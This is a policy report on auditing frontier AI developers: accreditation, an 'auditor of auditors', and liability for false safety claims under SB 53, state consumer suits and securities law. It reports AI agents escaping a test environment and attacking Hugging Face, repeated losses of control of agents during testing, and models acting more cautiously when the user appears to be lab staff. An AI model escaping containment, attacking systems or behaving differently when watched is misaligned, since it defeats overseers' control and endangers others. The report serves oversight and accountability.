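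The proposed FRONTIER Act would require audits across the United States. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the bill, which was still before Congress in September 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the audit requirement but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.

The FRONTIER Act would have an independent organisation determine whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. This is much harder than checking whether a company followed its own rules. An auditor with little technical knowledge could confirm that a review took place, but judging whether the safeguards are good enough requires at least as much expertise as designing them. Who approves these organisations, and on what evidence, would therefore matter even more than in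 Illinois.

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers the use of an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so it gives nobody the legal power to reject a company's choice of auditor or to remove a bad one.

### Accreditation and an "auditor of auditors"

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme in which auditors would first show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment. Organisations could earn accreditation based on their qualified staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could still help with limited tasks, such as technical analysis, and learn on the job.

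The audit team would need to cover every skill between its members, though no single person would need them all. Chiodo argues that an audit team should match the development team role for role, because otherwise nobody can audit the work done in the unmatched roles. Auditors also have to keep up with new research. In August 2026, the evaluator Transluce reported that frontier models were slightly more cautious when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. An auditor who didn't know this and tested a model from an employee's account might overestimate the model's safety.

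Accreditation shows that an auditor was competent when they earned it. To check their later work, Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The United States set up the PCAOB after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to oversee the firms that audit public companies. An AI version would set standards, inspect audits, fine bad auditors and revoke their accreditation. The government would approve its standards, but as a nonprofit it could pay higher salaries than a government agency does. A significant share of its board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

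The new body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much as Gujarat's engineering colleges repeated pollution readings. It could also measure how often two auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Both methods would test an auditor's work more directly than a certificate does. However, the PCAOB oversees auditors whose clients still choose and pay them, so a similar body for AI would need separate rules on payment to remove that conflict of interest.

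Financial auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their income as a threat to their independence. An AI auditor whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to keep each one below 15%. Only twelve companies had frontier safety policies in December 2025, so one auditor would need more than half of them as clients, or substantial work outside frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues therefore think AI may need a higher limit.

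Many AI experts own shares in the companies they would audit, and excluding them all might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would ban lead auditors from holding shares in the company but let other team members hold them if they disclose it. A specialist could still profit from a favourable finding, and the lead auditor might not know enough about the subject to notice if it was biased.

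Several contributors to the proposal work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business from it. These contributors also know the practical problems better than most people do. But a new oversight body should not let established auditors write rules that keep competitors out.

### Growing too fast

Auditing firms can develop the same competence gap as the developers they check. Suppose there are 100 experienced frontier AI auditors, and new laws triple the number needed within a year. If 10% of the original auditors leave, perhaps for better-paid jobs at developers, newcomers will make up

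1 − 0.9 / 3 = 70%

of the profession. There would be more than two newcomers for each of the 90 remaining experts, and an accreditation programme under pressure to fill these jobs might lower its pass mark.

Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting academic researchers, who often have the technical skills and could use the extra income. These researchers would still need training in how to audit. Brundage and colleagues also propose regular public reports on how many audits the industry can do at a given quality, so that lawmakers don't demand more than auditors can deliver.

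The shortage also makes it harder to punish bad auditors. Scholl notes that governments have chosen not to drive large accounting firms out of business because so few would remain. If only three organisations could audit a frontier developer, a regulator would probably hesitate to remove one, even after a serious failure.

An oversight body could at least test new auditors before they lead an audit by giving them an old evaluation with a hidden fault, the same kind of exercise that would test a developer's own staff. It could let those who miss the fault work only under supervision. Lawmakers could also phase in mandatory audits, starting with the developers of the most capable models and extending them to other developers as more auditors pass the test.

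## What does the law do about false or misleading safety claims?

Since 1 January 2026, California has banned frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. No authority appears to have penalised a developer under that or any other law for a false safety metric or a false claim about staff competence. The main cases so far are lawsuits against OpenAI that rely on older consumer protection and public nuisance laws, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

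### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its stricter rules apply only to "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. It can put these summaries in a system card. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months, but that summary isn't public.

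The law bans any frontier developer from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about following their own frameworks. The ban isn't limited to official documents, so a developer could break it in a blog post. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The ban therefore wouldn't normally cover a false claim about how a chatbot treats suicidal users.

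The law makes an exception for a developer that honestly believed its claim, if the claim was also reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 97% of requests for help with weapons, but a faulty grader has inflated the figure. If competent engineers had checked the grader and missed a subtle fault, the exception would probably cover the developer. If nobody had checked it, a court could find that the developer was honest but unreasonable. Staff competence could therefore matter in court even though SB 53 sets no standard for it. A developer that knew its evaluators often missed serious faults would find it harder to defend relying on their results.

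The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The penalty applies only to large developers, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 0.2% of that revenue, and it is a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

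### Protection for whistleblowers

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer believed its own claim, so the law depends heavily on employees who know. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain colleagues. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if it turns out to be wrong.

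If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever made a report monthly updates. Kodama and Chen add that a more general California law protects employees in any role who report violations of SB 53, including false statements about catastrophic risk.

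SB 53's special whistleblower protections don't cover reports to journalists. They also don't cover contractors, who may run or grade safety tests and so may be among the first to notice a false figure.

### "Trust but verify" and its gaps

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that policymakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Government bodies are then supposed to verify what the companies claim.

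So far the law relies more on trusting developers than on checking their claims. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk but, unlike Illinois's law, doesn't require an outside audit. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

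Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but they want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. They also say the state must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic, an adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another writer has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

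SB 53 leaves a large gap in incident reporting. It requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, though they must also report some cases in which a model deceives its developer. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so SB 53 may not have required the company to report the attack.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. False statements count as violations, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

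The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models for intentionally or negligently giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

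This rule covers only what a company tells the Commission, so publishing a misleading system card would not break it. However, the Commission can ask for the evidence behind the card, and the company would then have to correct the claim or risk a fine for repeating it. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026.

### Consumer protection law

General laws against deceiving customers also apply to AI developers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but didn't say which products or claims it was examining. The investigation doesn't mean that any of these companies has been found to have broken the law.

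A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. A developer that advertised its agents as "isolated" and only later tested whether they could reach the internet could be breaking the law even if the test showed that they couldn't. It is less clear how these rules would apply to a technical figure deep in a system card, since few consumers read system cards. For a first offence, the FTC normally has to seek an order against the company, and can fine the company only if it breaks that order.

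States have moved faster. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's Office describes the case as the first of its kind by a state in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed its own suit. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable people to harm, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states' demands include a limit on developing models that can improve themselves, unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values.

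OpenAI replied that no system is perfect, that it had introduced protections for different age groups, and that it would keep improving them. In response to a similar suit by Texas, it said it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

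California's own suit, filed on 16 November 2026, has more to do with how developers test their models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The office alleges that the company instead ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped the test environment, and failed to follow its own internal policies.

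OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face itself and doesn't deny it. The allegations that its safety assurances were misleading and its testing was unlawful have not been tested in court. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, Associated Press, 2026).

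One allegation concerns a safety figure. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that the 80 are not separately confirmed cyberattacks. The public figure would be misleading if OpenAI had presented it as a complete count. It would be easier to defend if the company had described the 27 as examples, used a narrower definition in public, or found the others later.

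The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance, and is not seeking SB 53's $1 million penalties. It could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful" business practice. It is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If a court counted 80 incidents once for each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be

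80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

If it instead counted each of a million customers who saw a misleading promise, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it tests models, which could matter more than the penalties.

### Securities law

A developer that sells shares to the public in the United States must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought the shares can themselves sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake, so good faith would not protect it as it could under SB 53.

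The sums can also be much larger. If a company sold $10 billion of shares and their price fell by 5% because a safety claim turned out to be false, investors could claim about $500 million, which is 500 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

A judgement such as "low risk" is harder to challenge than a number. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. An obvious example would be a developer writing "we believe our models pose a low risk" without having tested them.

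This law is becoming relevant to frontier developers. In documents for its planned share sale, Anthropic discusses whether it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, and the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, has published a letter that refers to OpenAI's planned share offering. Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stands when it takes effect, so a company has a strong reason to correct doubtful claims in its drafts.

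### How these laws would treat a false claim about staff

All of these laws could apply to a claim about certification, although none mentions certified evaluators. For example, they could apply if a developer states that all its evaluators are certified without counting the uncertified contractors who run many of its tests for catastrophic risks.

| Law | When the claim could lead to liability |
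|---|---|
| SB 53 | It is material to how the developer manages catastrophic risk, and the developer made it in bad faith or unreasonably |
| FTC Act | It is likely to mislead customers about something that affects their choices, or the developer had no reasonable basis for it |
| Securities Act, Section 11 | It appears in the registration statement and would matter to a reasonable investor |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | The developer repeats it, intentionally or negligently, in reply to a formal request from the Commission |

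All four are harder to use against a vague claim. "We employ world-class safety experts" might impress customers and investors as much as a claim about certification, but it would be hard to prove false.

### Do penalties make companies honest or quiet?

A penalty deters a company from lying only if the company expects the penalty to cost more than it would gain by lying. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million has an expected cost of $100,000 per violation. Reporting an honest result could easily cost the company more if it delayed a major release. However, a false statement can also lead to legal claims from investors, make it harder to keep staff, and give the state evidence for a wider case.

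Penalties can also discourage companies from making precise claims. Suppose a developer publishes 40 safety figures, each with an independent 1% chance of containing a serious error. The chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%.

A developer that writes only "we test our models rigorously" avoids nearly all of this risk, but readers learn nothing. The same is true of vague promises in a safety framework, because they are harder to break.

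The best argument for SB 53's good-faith exception is that it lets an honest and careful developer publish 40 figures without fearing a fine if one turns out to be wrong. The drawback is that the attorney general has to find out what the company knew and how carefully it checked, which is difficult without internal records or a witness.

Lawmakers can also limit vagueness by specifying what companies must publish. New York has partly done this by requiring more detailed frameworks. A law could go further and require companies to disclose the number of trials, the test settings and the share of graders who had passed a practical test. Companies would then find it harder to avoid liability by leaving out details.

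Investigations may also make developers more reluctant to give outside evaluators access, if they expect regulators to obtain the evaluators' files. Brinsa reports that the FTC plans to request information from METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's cooperation. Mandatory access would reduce this reluctance's effect, because developers could no longer protect themselves by refusing.

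### Should federal law replace the states' reporting duties?

A federal law could override, or pre-empt, the duties states have imposed. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 but said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. In 2026 Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, writes that the draft would have stopped states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations, or report incidents. He thinks it would have undone most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York.

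After criticism, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and attributed the problem to communication. Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on pre-emption. Wiblin took this to mean that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but could not themselves halt a model's training or release.

According to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, supporters of pre-emption argue that 50 sets of rules would burden American companies and help their foreign rivals, especially in China. State rules do differ. California and New York, for example, give developers different deadlines for reporting incidents, and staff who write several versions of a report have less time to investigate what happened. Catastrophic risks also cross state borders, so it makes sense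 for a federal agency to collect the evidence.

Opponents answer that states are the ones acting. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general told Congress that states must be able to use existing laws and develop new approaches to AI's risks (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Wiblin adds that Anthropic's draft would have left the power to halt dangerous training with one cabinet member and one federal court. He suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases to that court too.

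A federal law's effect on false claims would depend on what it replaced the state duties with. If it removed them without requiring equivalent reports, states might still be able to sue over misleading promises, but they would have less evidence to check the promises against. A national version of SB 53 would extend its reporting rules to every state, along with the weak verification that Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises.

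As a compromise, SB 53 already lets developers follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of California's, if the Office of Emergency Services has designated the federal rule as equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses this option and breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53, so California can still seek a penalty. Congress could extend this approach to safety frameworks and test results. Developers would then write one report, but more than one authority could penalize them if it were false.
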